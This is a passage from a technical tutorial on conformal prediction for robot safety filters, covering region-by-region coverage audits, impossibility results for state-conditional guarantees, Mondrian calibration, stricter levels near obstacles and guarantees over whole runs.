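in all but a share δ of the states visited. The robot's V is 0.011, so coverage must be at least 64% in all but 10% of steps. The average alone would only imply 50%. For all but 2% of steps, the inequality gives 22%, which is far below the true 76%. It also does not identify the bad states, which may well be the ones near the boundary.

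V is hard to estimate. Colombo estimates the coverage at each point from its roughly log n nearest neighbours, which is six for a thousand examples. At 95% coverage, sampling noise from six neighbours alone produces a variance of about 0.008, even if coverage is the same everywhere. The estimates of V on Colombo's four datasets range from 0.007 to 0.015, so sampling noise may account for much of them.

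#### Weighting towards the boundary

ERT has a more serious limitation for safety, which the weighted coverage gap shares. Both average over the states visited, and the robot rarely visits dangerous states. Of the delivery robot's average absolute gap of 0.055, far states contribute 0.027, middle states 0.015 and near states only 0.012. Far states contribute the most because the bound there is slightly too loose, which is harmless. Even if every near step were a miss, near states would contribute only 0.019.

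The remedy is to weight each step by how much an error there would matter. One simple choice is

w(h) = exp(−h/h₀),

where h₀ is the barrier value at which errors begin to become harmless. The weighted ERT multiplies each term of the sum by w(hᵢ) and divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of N. It is still a lower bound on the correspondingly weighted gap, since the argument about the classifier's mistakes applies to each state separately. The classifier should train with the same weights, or it may neglect the few steps that count most.

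Suppose the robot's barrier value is typically 10 cm in near states, 50 cm in middle ones and 2 m in far ones, and h₀ is 25 cm. The measures then compare as follows.

| Measure | Value for the delivery robot | Share supplied by near states |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gap, weighted by visits | 0.055 | 22% |
| Average squared gap, weighted by visits | 0.011 | 65% |
| Plain coverage gap over the three regions | 0.27 | 73% |
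| Average absolute gap, weighted by exp(−h/h₀) | 0.41 | 79% |

The engineer has to choose h₀ before seeing the results, because the figure depends on it. A sensible value is the distance that the largest plausible error could use up. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. With these weights, 10,000 steps carry about as much information as 580 equally weighted ones, and correlation within runs reduces that further.

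The required coverage can also vary with the state. Braun and colleagues extend ERT to a target of 1−α(x), so an engineer could require 99% coverage near the boundary and 90% elsewhere, then test the bound against that rule.

### Step 5: confirm the regions on fresh runs

A search through many regions will find some that look bad by chance. If 20 regions all meet their target and the engineer tests each at the 5% level on independent data, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The runs used to find a region that looks bad therefore cannot also serve as evidence that it is bad.

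Cherian and Candès recommend splitting the audit data in half. The engineer fits a small decision tree to one half to predict misses. Each leaf of the tree defines a region in plain terms, such as "barrier value below 40 cm and turning faster than one radian per second". The engineer then tests those regions on the other half. For a robot, both halves must again consist of whole runs. If the tree produces five candidate regions, the simplest correction is to test each at the 1% level rather than 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

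How strict an audit must be depends on what the engineer wants to claim. Cherian and Candès regard wrongly certifying a group as good as a worse mistake than wrongly flagging it as bad. They limit the expected share of false flags, for example to 10%, but require all certificates to hold at once with high probability. To set the bounds for certificates, they resample the data many times and record the largest deviation over all groups in each resample. They applied this to a 90% prediction interval with a single input between 0 and 5, checking all 1,275 sub-intervals with end points at multiples of 0.1. With 95% confidence, no sub-interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%, and none of length 2 had coverage below 83.0%. Their method resamples individual examples, so a robot's engineer would have to resample runs instead.

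Certifying that a region meets a coverage target requires some tolerance below the target. In another of their simulations, they used 1,600 examples and could certify only about 6% of the sub-intervals whose coverage exceeded the 90% target, because most were too close to 90% for the data to show a difference. It is more realistic to certify that a region's coverage is at least, say, 85%.

### Step 6: report direction and size beside the rate

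One region can be much more dangerous than another with the same miss rate. The audit report should therefore give, for each region, how many misses overestimated the distance and by how much the error exceeded the bound. For the delivery robot, half of the misses in each region are overestimates. Misses exceed the bound by an average of 0.7 cm in far states, 2.0 cm in middle states and 6.5 cm in near states.

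The direction of the error also helps the engineer choose a remedy. If nearly all near misses are overestimates of similar size, the network has a systematic bias, and subtracting it may be enough. If they include both overestimates and underestimates, as here, only a better model or a larger bound will help.

Two more figures connect misses to collisions. The first is the share of near steps in which an overestimate used up both the bound and the slack, and the second is the largest number of consecutive misses in each run.

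### States the robot never visited

The log cannot be used to measure how the bound performs in states that the log does not contain. Such gaps are common near the boundary because the filter is designed to keep the robot away from it. The table from step 2 should list the number of steps and runs in every cell, including the empty ones, for which the exact interval is 0% to 100%. These gaps are easy to miss with a classifier because it produces a prediction for any state. For example, a decision tree trained on speeds up to 1.5 m/s treats a speed of 3 m/s the same as 1.5 m/s.

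The engineer can fill some of the gaps in the data by deliberately bringing the robot into states it rarely visits. If 300 independent ordinary runs never enter a region, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of similar runs will enter it, but the bound's miss rate there could be anything.

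## What can be guaranteed state by state

An engineer whose audit finds a 64% miss rate near the boundary will probably want a guarantee for each state instead of one for the average. The strongest such guarantee, conditional coverage, holds at every state. No method can guarantee this for all possible distributions of states and errors and still give useful bounds. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). The engineer therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee or assume something about how the errors depend on the state.

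### Why no method covers every state

Suppose a method guaranteed 95% conditional coverage for every distribution. The delivery robot's engineer applies it to 1,000 independent calibration steps and looks up the bound for one state x, such as being 12 cm from a glass door and moving at 0.8 m/s. The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues compares the actual world with one where one step in a million puts the robot in exactly state x, and the network is then always wrong by 10 m. All other steps are unchanged.

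The guarantee also holds in the altered world, so the bound at x must be at least 10 m there with probability at least 95%. But the probability that 1,000 steps from the altered world include one of these extra visits is at most 0.1%. If they include none, the calibration data have the same distribution as in the actual world, and the method returns the same bounds. The bound at x must therefore be at least 10 m with probability at least 94.9% in the actual world too, even if the network is never wrong by more than a few centimetres near that door.

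The argument works for any distance in place of 10 m, and making the extra visits rarer brings the probability as close to 95% as one likes. The bound at x is therefore infinite with probability at least 95%, and the same is true at any other state. A real robot would never return to exactly the same state, but the argument doesn't need it to, because Vovk's proof changes the errors in a small region of states instead of at a single point.

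Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a method whose state-by-state guarantee holds for all distributions cannot limit its infinite bounds to cases where the errors behave strangely. Its bounds are useless for every distribution in which no single state has positive probability, including the smooth ones. For these distributions, the method is no more informative than one that ignores the data, returns an infinite bound 95% of the time and rules out every error the other 5%.

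A state that the robot visits repeatedly is an exception, because the engineer can calibrate on examples from that state alone. Rounding the measurements makes every state repeatable in principle, but is not very practical. Distances up to 5 m in steps of 1 cm and speeds up to 1.5 m/s in steps of 1 cm/s give 75,000 states. A 95% bound would need 19 examples for each state, or about 1.4 million in total.

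### Coverage in every large set of states

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study a weaker target that tolerates failures in very small pockets. It requires

P(E ≤ q(X), given that X lies in A) ≥ 1−α

for every set of states A in which the robot spends at least a share δ of its steps. With δ = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as δ approaches zero it becomes conditional coverage. Unlike region coverage, it doesn't require the engineer to name the sets. If turning near glass doors makes up at least a share δ of the steps, the target covers it even if nobody thought of it.

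A simple way to reach this target is to lower α to αδ everywhere. By the earlier α/p limit, miscoverage in any such set A is then at most αδ divided by the share of steps spent in A. That share is at least δ, so miscoverage in A is at most α.

The delivery robot spends 2% of its steps in near states. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, αδ is 0.001, so the engineer has to calibrate at 99.9%. This gives a bound of about 19.6 cm everywhere, which is right for near states but five times as wide as necessary for far states.

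How much a higher coverage level widens the bound depends on how often large errors occur. If the errors were normally distributed with the same spread in every state, raising the coverage level from 95% to 99.9% would widen the bound by a factor of 1.7. If the probability of an error larger than t fell as 1/t², the factor would be about seven.

A 99.9% level also needs at least 999 calibration examples, which could mean 999 separate runs. With 999, the bound is the largest score in the set, so a single example determines it. About 37% of such calibration sets would give the delivery robot less than 95% coverage in near states. To be 95% confident that the set actually drawn gives at least 95% coverage there, the engineer needs 2,995 independent examples.

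The guarantee does not cover sets of states that make up less than a fraction δ of the steps. At the 99.9% level, the bound could fail on every visit to a set that makes up 0.1% of the steps. Reducing δ to 0.001 would extend the guarantee to sets of that size, but it requires a 99.995% level and at least 19,999 examples.

Colombo proves a related result about individual states. At the 99.9% level, coverage is at least 95% in at least 98% of the states visited. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it exempts some states without identifying them. For the delivery robot, the exempt states could all be near ones. Even then, the target of Barber and colleagues ensures 95% coverage on average over the near states, since they make up 2% of the steps.

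### Why a cleverer method gains little

Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can reach this target for all distributions with bounds much smaller than those that marginal coverage at level 1−αδ requires. Write L(1−a) for the smallest average bound with marginal coverage 1−a that someone could choose if they knew the full distribution of states and errors. If no single state has positive probability, the average bound of any method that reaches the target is at least the smallest value of

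(1−α)/(1−cα) · L(1−cαδ)

over all c between 0 and 1. The c allows for methods that sometimes return an empty bound at random. With α = 0.05, the fraction is never below 0.95, and L(1−cαδ) is never smaller than L(1−αδ). The average bound is therefore at least 95% of L(99.9%).

For the delivery robot, L(99.9%) is about 7.6 cm, so no method can average less than about 7.2 cm. If the engineer knew the right 95% bound for each of the three regions, the average would be 4.5 cm.

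The result concerns only the average width, so varying the width by region could still be better than using 19.6 cm everywhere. If the engineer knew the typical error in each region and scaled the bound to it, calibration at 99.9% would give 6.6 cm in far states, 13 cm in middle ones and 33 cm in near ones. The average would be close to the minimum, but the bound in near states would be much larger than the 19.6 cm that 95% coverage requires there.

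The proof again uses the fact that states do not repeat. In the actual world, the largest 2% of errors may be bad luck that could have happened in any state. In another possible world, each state always produces the same error, and the states with the largest errors make up 2% of the steps. The target requires 95% coverage in that set of states. Calibration data in which no state occurs twice look the same in both worlds, so the method must also cover about 95% of the largest 2% of errors in the actual world. It can therefore miss only about 0.1% of all errors. Someone who knew that the errors were pure chance could use an ordinary 95% bound, which would cover none of the largest 2% but still give 95% coverage in every state.

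### Choosing a weaker guarantee or a stronger assumption

There are four common ways around these results. Three require coverage only for certain sets of states and assume nothing about how the errors vary with the state. The fourth is meant to give coverage at every state, but it assumes a limit on how fast the error can change.

| Approach | What the engineer has to supply | What can still go wrong |
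|---|---|---|
| A finite list of regions | The regions, and for a 95% bound at least 19 examples in each | The bound can fail in a small part of a region |
| A weighted neighbourhood of the current state | A measure of similarity between states, and the size of the neighbourhood | Coverage is an average over the neighbourhood and may be too low at its centre |
| A chosen class of functions of the state | The functions, such as speed or barrier value | The bound can fail in a pattern that none of the functions captures |
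| A known limit on how fast the error changes | A constant at least as large as the true one | The bound can fail anywhere the error changes faster |

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Candès, 2023) describes a spectrum between marginal and conditional coverage. Let M be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. Coverage is exactly 1−α at every state if the average of (M − α)·f(X) is zero for every function f of the state X. Marginal coverage requires this only for constant functions, and an engineer can choose a class of functions between these two extremes. Including a function that is 1 inside a region and 0 outside gives coverage in that region. Including one that peaks at the current state and falls off around it gives coverage in a weighted neighbourhood of that state.

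The list of sets can even be infinite. Barber and colleagues give a method that guarantees coverage in, for example, every ball of states that contains at least a share δ of the steps. For each state, it uses the largest bound calibrated on any ball that contains the state and has enough data. They show that how much larger the bounds must be depends on the VC dimension of the sets, which is the largest number of points from which the sets can pick out every possible subset. For balls in a four-dimensional state space, it is five. If the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(ln n)², the bounds are close to the best possible ones of this type. If it reaches about twice the number of examples, the method can do no better than lowering α everywhere. Searching all the balls is difficult in practice, and they leave open how to do it efficiently.

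Region coverage is usually the better choice when an engineer can say in advance which states are dangerous. For the delivery robot, a separate bound for states with a small estimated barrier value addresses the failure the audit found without widening the bound elsewhere in the building. Lowering α everywhere makes more sense when the dangerous states are unknown and the robot has plenty of room.

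### Bounds from a limit on how fast the error changes

The impossibility proof relies on a tiny region of states where the network's error is huge. If the error is 3 cm in one state and 10 m in a state only 5 cm away, it changes by about 200 cm per centimetre. An engineer who can rule out such a rapid change can also rule out such a region.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, do this for learned models of motion. They assume that the true motion is deterministic, so the model's error is a fixed function of the state and the command. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of this function. If the error at a sampled point xᵢ was Eᵢ, then the error at a new point x is at most

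Eᵢ + L · (distance from x to xᵢ).

This bound holds for every sampled point, so the engineer can use the point that gives the smallest value. The resulting bound grows with distance from the data. To get a single bound for a whole area, the engineer takes the largest sampled error and adds L times the largest distance from any point in the area to its nearest sample. In a one-dimensional example, the largest sampled error is 0.116, the largest distance is 0.363 and L is 0.192, which gives a bound of 0.186. If L is correct, the error never exceeds this bound in the area, so coverage is 100% at every state there.

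The method needs dense data. Halving the distance between samples takes about 2^d times as many samples in d dimensions. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six commands, that is a factor of 4,096. Knuth and colleagues trained the quadrotor's model on nine million samples and used another million to estimate L. They also keep the planned path close to the training data, because the bound is valid only there. In 500 simulated plans past obstacles, the quadrotor never collided. The bound of 0.134 was quite conservative, since the largest deviation from a planned path in their tests without obstacles was about 0.01.

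The main problem is finding L. The steepest slope between any two samples can only be too low, because the error may change faster somewhere between them. Knuth and colleagues record the steepest slope in each of many random batches of pairs, fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these slopes, and use that limit plus a safety margin as L. They choose the margin so that L is large enough with probability 97.5%, but that figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Their planner needs three such constants, so the probability that all three are large enough is about 93%.

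A pocket with no samples contributes no slopes to this estimate of L, so the estimate misses the same regions as the calibration data. If the true L in the one-dimensional example were twice the estimate, errors could reach 0.256, above the bound of 0.186. These errors would recur on every visit to the same states, because the error at each state is fixed. No finite L is large enough where the error jumps, as it can when a robot part touches an edge or a wheel reaches slippery ground.

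Random errors cause a similar problem, because two visits to the same state can produce different errors, which makes the slope infinite. The engineer can instead assume a limit on how fast coverage changes. Suppose a region spans 20 cm of barrier value and its own bound has 95% coverage on average. Some state in the region then has at least 95% coverage, and every other state in the region is within 20 cm of it in barrier value. If coverage depends only on the barrier value and changes by at most one percentage point per 5 cm, it is at least 91% at every state in the region.

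Lei and Wasserman also combine regions with smoothness. Their method guarantees coverage in each region for any distribution, and it approaches conditional coverage as the data grow and the regions shrink, provided the distribution is smooth enough. If the smoothness assumption is wrong, the guarantee for each region still holds and only the one for individual states is lost, whereas the method of Knuth and colleagues guarantees nothing if its constant is too small.

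## Calibrating separately in regions chosen in advance

To get region coverage, the engineer divides the state space into regions, groups the calibration examples by region, and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. If region k contains n_k examples and the engineer tolerates miscoverage α_k there, the region's bound q_k is the ⌈(n_k+1)(1−α_k)⌉-th smallest of those n_k scores. At run time, the filter looks up the robot's region and subtracts that region's bound. With plenty of data and 95% coverage in every region, the delivery robot's bounds would be 3.9 cm in far states, 7.8 cm in middle ones and 19.6 cm in near ones.

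Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian, according to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020). The early examples came from classification. The software paper *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) recounts one from a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues. A classifier of handwritten digits had the intended error rate of 5% overall but 11.7% on the fives.

The guarantee follows from the ranking argument of the first section. Suppose that 19 calibration examples are near the boundary and the robot's next state is too. Swapping any two of these 20 examples doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, and the same 20 places in the list still hold near examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the near examples are therefore exchangeable among themselves, so the new error has a 1/20 probability of exceeding the largest of the 19 calibration scores,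 which is the 95% bound.

This argument uses examples from only one region at a time, so the data need to be exchangeable only within each region, as *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) notes. The delivery robot's regional bounds would therefore still hold after a move to a building with narrower corridors. Each region can also have its own error score. In near states, the engineer could score only overestimates of the distance, which would reduce the 95% bound from 19.6 to 16.4 cm.

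### Why the regions come before the scores

The engineer has to fix the regions without looking at the calibration scores. Suppose the near region contains 20 calibration examples, and the one with the largest error lies at the border. If the engineer moves the border by a centimetre, that example falls into the middle region. The near bound is now the largest of the remaining 19 scores, which is the second largest of the original 20. On average over calibration sets, the second largest of 20 scores covers only 19/21 of new errors, or about 90.5%, so miscoverage in the near region roughly doubles.

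If the calibration errors influence where a region's border is drawn, they are no longer exchangeable with a new error, which had no such influence. *Adaptive Uncertainty Quantification for Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem for groups that a decision tree learns from calibration scores. Regions based on training data or an earlier audit avoid this problem. For example, an engineer whose audit found failures near glass doors can make the area near glass doors a region, but then has to calibrate it on fresh runs.

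### What to split by

The barrier value is a natural choice because the filter already computes it and it measures how close the robot is to danger, but states with the same barrier value can have very different errors. The car from the first section has h = 1 when it is 3.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, and also when it is 41 m away at 20 m/s. A camera may well estimate the shorter distance much more accurately than the longer one. If fast states make up a tenth of the near region, a bound with 95% coverage in that region could still fail in half of the fast states.

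Speed is closer to the cause of many errors, but regions based on speed alone group a fast robot in an open hall with a fast robot approaching a door. Combining three ranges of speed with three ranges of barrier value separates these cases but creates nine regions, and the most important one, where the robot is moving fast near the safety boundary, probably has the least calibration data.

An option that needs less calibration data is to calibrate three bounds by barrier value and three by speed, then use the larger of the two that apply to a given state. This gives 95% coverage among near states and among fast states, but does not guarantee it among states that are both. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès) gives a less conservative method that achieves exact coverage in each group of any finite collection, even when the groups overlap.

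Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, combines the two variables in one number. Its inverse is related to how quickly nearby objects move across the camera image, so it may track motion blur. But time to collision doesn't account for braking. The car at 41 m and 20 m/s has about two seconds until collision, and an emergency stop would leave one metre to spare. At 10 m and 5 m/s, it also has two seconds, but an emergency stop would leave 7.5 m.

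For robots that touch things, contact can matter more than distance. *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* includes a simulation in which a controller tilts a board to roll a marble through a maze with pits. A single 90% bound on the marble's next position covered 76.4% of the outcomes in free space, 96.4% of those along a wall and 99.0% of those in a corner. Walls restrict the marble's movement, which makes its position easier to predict, so the bound needed to be wider in free space rather than next to obstacles.

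With regions that took the marble's next contact into account, the three figures were 90.0%, 90.2% and 90.6%. With regions based only on the current state and command, coverage in free space was still 83.7%. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole one millimetre wider than the peg. It succeeded in 78% of 50 attempts with the contact-based regions and in 48% with a single bound.

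Regions can also group states by how difficult they are to predict. Boström and Johansson (2020), in *Mondrian conformal regressors*, sort examples by estimated difficulty and calibrate each group separately. For a robot, this estimate could be the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. Any finite bound from this method is one of the observed errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The drawback for safety is that a group of difficult states can contain both harmless and dangerous ones.

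*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) splits by time rather than by state. Its robot, which balances on a ball, forecasts how obstacles will move, and each step of the forecast has its own bound. Every recorded obstacle trajectory supplies a score for every step, so this split needs less data than a split by state, which divides the examples among the regions.

### How much data each region needs

The minimum of 1/α − 1 examples for a finite bound applies to each region, so a 95% bound needs 19 examples in every region. The delivery robot spends 2% of its steps in near states, so 1,000 independent steps contain 20 near ones on average, with a 38% chance of fewer than 19. In that case, the near bound is infinite and the filter cannot certify any action in that region.

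The minimum number of examples gives a finite but unreliable bound. At the 95% level, the minimum is 19 examples, and the bound is the largest of their scores. It covers less than 85% of future errors only if all 19 scores are among the smallest 85% of errors. For independent examples, the probability of this is 0.85¹⁹, or about 4.6%. So roughly one calibration in twenty has coverage below 85%, even though the average over calibrations is 95%.

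| Permitted miscoverage | Examples needed for a finite bound | Coverage in the worst one in twenty calibrations with that many examples | Examples needed to reach the target with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | below 85.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | below 97.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | below 99.7% | 2,995 |

In each row, the unlucky calibrations have at least about three times the permitted miscoverage. The last column comes from the exact binomial condition in Vovk, with the largest score as the bound. If the engineer keeps the ordinary rank and collects more data, one calibration in twenty at the 95% level has coverage below 91% with 99 examples, and below 93.8% with 999.

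For the delivery robot, the correct near bound is 19.6 cm. Nine out of ten calibrations with 19 near examples would give a bound between about 15 and 30 cm. Two engineers using the same method on identical robots might therefore get bounds so different that one robot squeezes past obstacles with too little margin and the other refuses to enter a corridor.

With more regions, an unlucky calibration in at least one of them is more likely. With ten regions of 19 examples each, there is a 40% chance that at least one has coverage below about 85%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that all three regions reach 95% coverage needs 80 examples in each, compared with 59 for a single region.

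All these numbers refer to independent examples, so it is safest to count only one step near the safety boundary, picked at random, from each run that visits the region.

If a region is very wide, the bound can still fail in a small part of it. For most robots, two or three regions are probably a sensible start, with borders where the audit shows a change in the errors. A further split is worthwhile only if the errors differ between the two parts and the smaller part still has enough examples.

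### A stricter level near the boundary

The permitted miscoverage can differ between regions. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where blocking a genuine email does more harm than letting spam through. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out the general theory with a separate error level for each category. The rank argument applies to each region separately, so it holds for any combination of levels, provided the engineer chooses them before seeing the bounds.

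Suppose the delivery robot's engineer permits 1% miscoverage in near states, 5% in middle ones and 10% in far ones. With plenty of data, the bounds are 25.8, 7.8 and 3.3 cm. Overall miscoverage rises to 9.4%, almost twice that of the pooled bound, so these bounds look worse if judged by marginal coverage alone. But they are safer, because miscoverage in near states falls from 64% to 1%.

The stricter level adds 6 cm to the margin near obstacles and raises the minimum number of near examples from 19 to 99. A level of 0.1% would require 999 examples and a margin of 33 cm. Relaxing the level in far states reduces the margin by only 6 mm here, and the filter rarely intervenes in those states. A looser level is more useful where the robot has little room but an error does little harm.

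### Margins that jump at the border

Separate bounds make the margin change abruptly when the robot crosses from one region to another. Suppose the delivery robot's near region begins at a barrier value of 25 cm, and all three regions use the 95% level. The filter subtracts 7.8 cm at an estimated 26 cm, leaving 18.2 cm, but it subtracts 19.6 cm at an estimated 24 cm, leaving 4.4 cm.

The filter's rule allows this remainder to shrink by at most 10% per time step, from 18.2 to 16.4 cm, so it rejects this move and any other across the border. The robot can never deliberately come closer than 25 cm, although the near bound alone would permit 19.6 cm. If noise in the estimate carries the robot across the border, the filter suddenly requires hard braking, and there may be no action that satisfies its rule. Filters that work in continuous time also need the rate at which the margin changes, which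 is undefined where the margin jumps.

Suganda and Hu smooth the jump with a buffer on the safer side of the border, where the bound changes linearly from one region's value to the other's. If the delivery robot's buffer extends from 25 to 45 cm, the bound grows from 7.8 to 19.6 cm as the robot approaches. The remainder then shrinks by about 1.6 cm for each centimetre the robot moves closer. A narrower buffer affects fewer states but makes the remainder shrink faster. Coverage in the middle region cannot decrease, because the bound in the buffer is never smaller than the region's own.

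This works only if the riskier region has the larger bound. Suganda and Hu assume it does because that region's level is stricter, but a stricter level guarantees a larger bound only when the scores are the same. The order can reverse if errors are smaller near the boundary, as with the marble in corners, or by chance if the near region has few examples. The buffer would then lower the bound below what the middle region needs. The simplest remedy is to raise the near bound to the middle region's value, which cannot reduce coverage in either region.

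### When the robot misjudges its region

A robot that estimates its state with a perception model also has to estimate which region it is in. *More examples*, from the documentation of the Python conformal prediction library crepes, allows categories of any form, as long as they use only information available both in calibration and at test time. If the filter looks up the region from the estimated state, the engineer must sort the calibration examples by estimated state too. If the examples are sorted by true state but the bound is looked up by estimated state, coverage is not guaranteed for either the true regions or the estimated ones.

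Even when the engineer does this correctly, the guarantee applies to states estimated to be near the boundary, which may not be the states truly near it. For example, with the 40 cm overestimate from the audit section, a robot 10 cm from the boundary gets the middle region's bound of only 7.8 cm.

Suppose this kind of mistake happens in a tenth of truly near steps. Those steps are 0.2% of all steps and only about 2.4% of the steps in the estimated middle region. The bound is allowed to fail in 5% of that region's steps, so it could fail in all of the mistaken ones and still meet its target there. If it does, and it holds in 95% of the other near steps, coverage in truly near states is about 86%. The additional misses are all overestimates, the dangerous direction of error.

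A guarantee for truly near states is possible if the true state is known during calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that region coverage also holds when the regions depend on the unknown truth. The engineer sorts the calibration examples by true state, and at run time the filter considers every region the robot could be in:

1. For each region, keep the true barrier values in that region that differ from the estimate by no more than the region's bound.
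2. Combine the values kept from all regions.
3. Use the lowest of them as the barrier value.

Suppose the bounds are again 7.8 cm in the middle region and 19.6 cm in the near region, which ends at 25 cm. If the estimate is 40 cm, the true value could be as low as 32.2 cm in the middle region, or between 20.4 and 25 cm in the near region. The filter uses the lowest possible value, 20.4 cm. At an estimate of 50 cm, no value in the near region is within 19.6 cm, so the filter uses 42.2 cm. In effect, the near bound applies up to an estimate of 44.6 cm instead of 25 cm. The stronger guarantee requires this wider zone, and the zone's edge needs a buffer too.

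The 40 cm overestimate would still be a miss, but it would count towards the near region's own 5% limit on misses. The marble simulation used the same construction because the marble's next contact is unknown when the filter has to predict it.

Sometimes the region is unknown even in the calibration data, for example if nobody recorded whether the floor was wet. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) can handle such regions, but its theory requires knowing the probability that each example belongs to each region.

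### A robot that follows another by camera

Suganda and Hu tested regional bounds on their camera follower in a simulation with two wheeled robots on an oval track. The follower measures the distance to the leader with a depth camera and estimates the leader's direction with a neural network trained on 200,000 images. The barrier value is the smallest of four margins, which are how far the distance is above 0.3 m, how far it is below 3 m, and how far the leader's angle is from the left and right edges of the camera's view, about 44 degrees to either side.

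Estimated barrier values of 0.1 and 0.45 divided the states into three regions. The near region lies within about 6 degrees of the edge of the view, and the far region covers about 18 degrees on either side of the center. Permitted miscoverage was 1% in the near region, 10% in the middle one and 45% in the far one. The buffers were 0.12 wide.

Calibration used 450 independent runs. Each run had a separate score for every region it visited, equal to the largest estimation error while the follower estimated that it was in that region. The 1% level requires at least 99 runs that visit the near region, but Suganda and Hu do not report how many did. If all 450 did, the near bound is the fourth-largest score for that region.

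The leader then drove a route that took the follower through all three regions, first directly behind the leader, then in a long turn, then with the leader near the edge of the view. Each method had 100 trials.

| Margin in the filter | Permitted miscoverage | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% |
| Far region's bound everywhere | 45% | 23% |
| Near region's bound everywhere | 1% | 73% |
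| A separate bound for each region | 1%, 10% and 45% | 95% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. With the far region's bound, the margin was too small near the edge of the view, and the follower lost the leader. With the near region's bound, the margin was often so large in calm states that the filter's quadratic program had no solution. The 95% success rate is far above the 44% that their theorem for whole runs guarantees at these levels.

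The experiment shows that a margin suited to one region can fail in another. It doesn't measure how much regional calibration improves on an ordinary pooled bound, because each of the two single bounds was calibrated on only one region. These bounds used different levels and were the extremes of the three regional settings. A bound calibrated on all states at 10%, for example, might have been large enough near the edge of the view without blocking the filter elsewhere.

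In the comparison with the near region's bound, both methods use the same bound in the near region, so the improvement from 73% to 95% must come from smaller margins in the middle and far regions. Those margins are smaller partly because errors there are smaller and partly because the permitted miscoverage is 10 or 45 times as high. Separating the two effects would require a trial of three regional bounds with the same permitted miscoverage, alongside one bound calibrated on the largest error in each whole run.

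## Guarantees for a run that crosses several regions

A visit to a region usually lasts many time steps, and a regional bound calibrated on single steps does not guarantee the same coverage over the whole visit. If the delivery robot spends 20 steps near an obstacle and failures of its 95% bound are independent across steps, the bound fails at least once in about two visits out of three. To get a guarantee for the whole visit, the engineer can calibrate on one score per run instead of one per step, as Suganda and Hu did for their camera follower.

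A run's score in region k is its largest error at any step there, including steps after it leaves and comes back. As with whole runs, each run gives only one score per region, however long it stays. The region's bound q_k is the usual quantile of these scores over the calibration runs that visit the region. By the ranking argument, a new run that visits region k has error at most q_k at every step there with probability at least 1 − α_k.

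### One bound for the whole run

The simpler alternative is a single bound calibrated on the largest error anywhere in the run. Suppose every run of the delivery robot has 900 far steps, 80 middle ones and 20 near ones, with independent errors. The 95% whole-run bound is then about 30 cm. The largest error of a run nearly always occurs in a near state, so 30 cm is also the correct bound for the near region alone. The far region would need only 8 cm and the middle one 14 cm. (Errors that persist from step to step would lower all of these figures.)

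A whole-run bound therefore covers errors in near states well if most runs include such states. Suppose instead that only 3% of runs visit near states, again for 20 steps each. The bound falls to about 14.5 cm, because the other 97% of runs largely determine it. In 96% of the runs that go near an obstacle, at least one error there exceeds the bound. The α/p limit applies to kinds of run as well as kinds of state.

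Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, describe the same problem for a car that predicts how pedestrians will cross a street at night. If 90% of the pedestrians are sober and 10% are drunk, a 90% bound on whole trajectories could hold only for the sober ones. In their simulations, a tenth of the trajectories had ten times the noise variance of the rest. A bound calibrated on the largest normalised error of each trajectory reached 90% coverage overall but was too narrow for the noisy trajectories and too wide for the others.

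### Runs that never visit the region

Region scores avoid this problem only if the engineer handles the other 97% of runs correctly. Write E_k for the largest error of a run in region k. Two statements about it look alike:

- Joint: P(the run visits region k and E_k > q_k) ≤ α.
- Visit-conditional: P(E_k > q_k, given that the run visits region k) ≤ α.

The joint probability equals the visit-conditional probability multiplied by p_k, the share of runs that visit the region. A visit-conditional bound of α therefore implies a joint bound of α, but a joint bound of α only limits the miscoverage probability on a visit to α/p_k.

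Suppose the engineer has 1,000 calibration runs, of which 30 visit the near region, and counts the other 970 as having zero error there. The 95% bound is the 951st smallest score, which is zero. Since no estimate is perfect, the error exceeds this bound on every visit. The joint statement still holds, because only 3% of runs visit the region and it allows misses in 5% of runs. A program makes this mistake if it initializes each run's largest error to zero and never removes the runs without a visit.

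If the engineer uses only the 30 visiting runs, the 95% bound is the largest of their 30 scores, and the visit-conditional statement holds. Keeping the zeros and lowering α to 5% of 3%, or 0.15%, gives the same bound here. Neither approach saves data, because the first takes about 630 runs on average to collect the 19 visits that a 95% bound requires, and the second needs at least 666 runs.

In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) state their regional guarantee in the joint form and number the scores as if every run had one in every region. In the follow-up paper, Geng and colleagues take scores only from runs that visit the region. Their formula requires the error to stay within the bound whenever the state is in the region, and a run that never goes there satisfies this automatically. Their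 procedure therefore gives a stronger guarantee than their formula states.

### Dividing the permitted miscoverage

The joint statement is still useful, because it is the one that adds up over regions. A run fails if its error exceeds the bound in at least one region. Adding the probabilities of failure in each region counts a run that fails in two regions twice, so the sum can only be too large:

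P(the run fails somewhere) ≤ P(it fails in region 1) + … + P(it fails in region K) ≤ α₁ + … + α_K.

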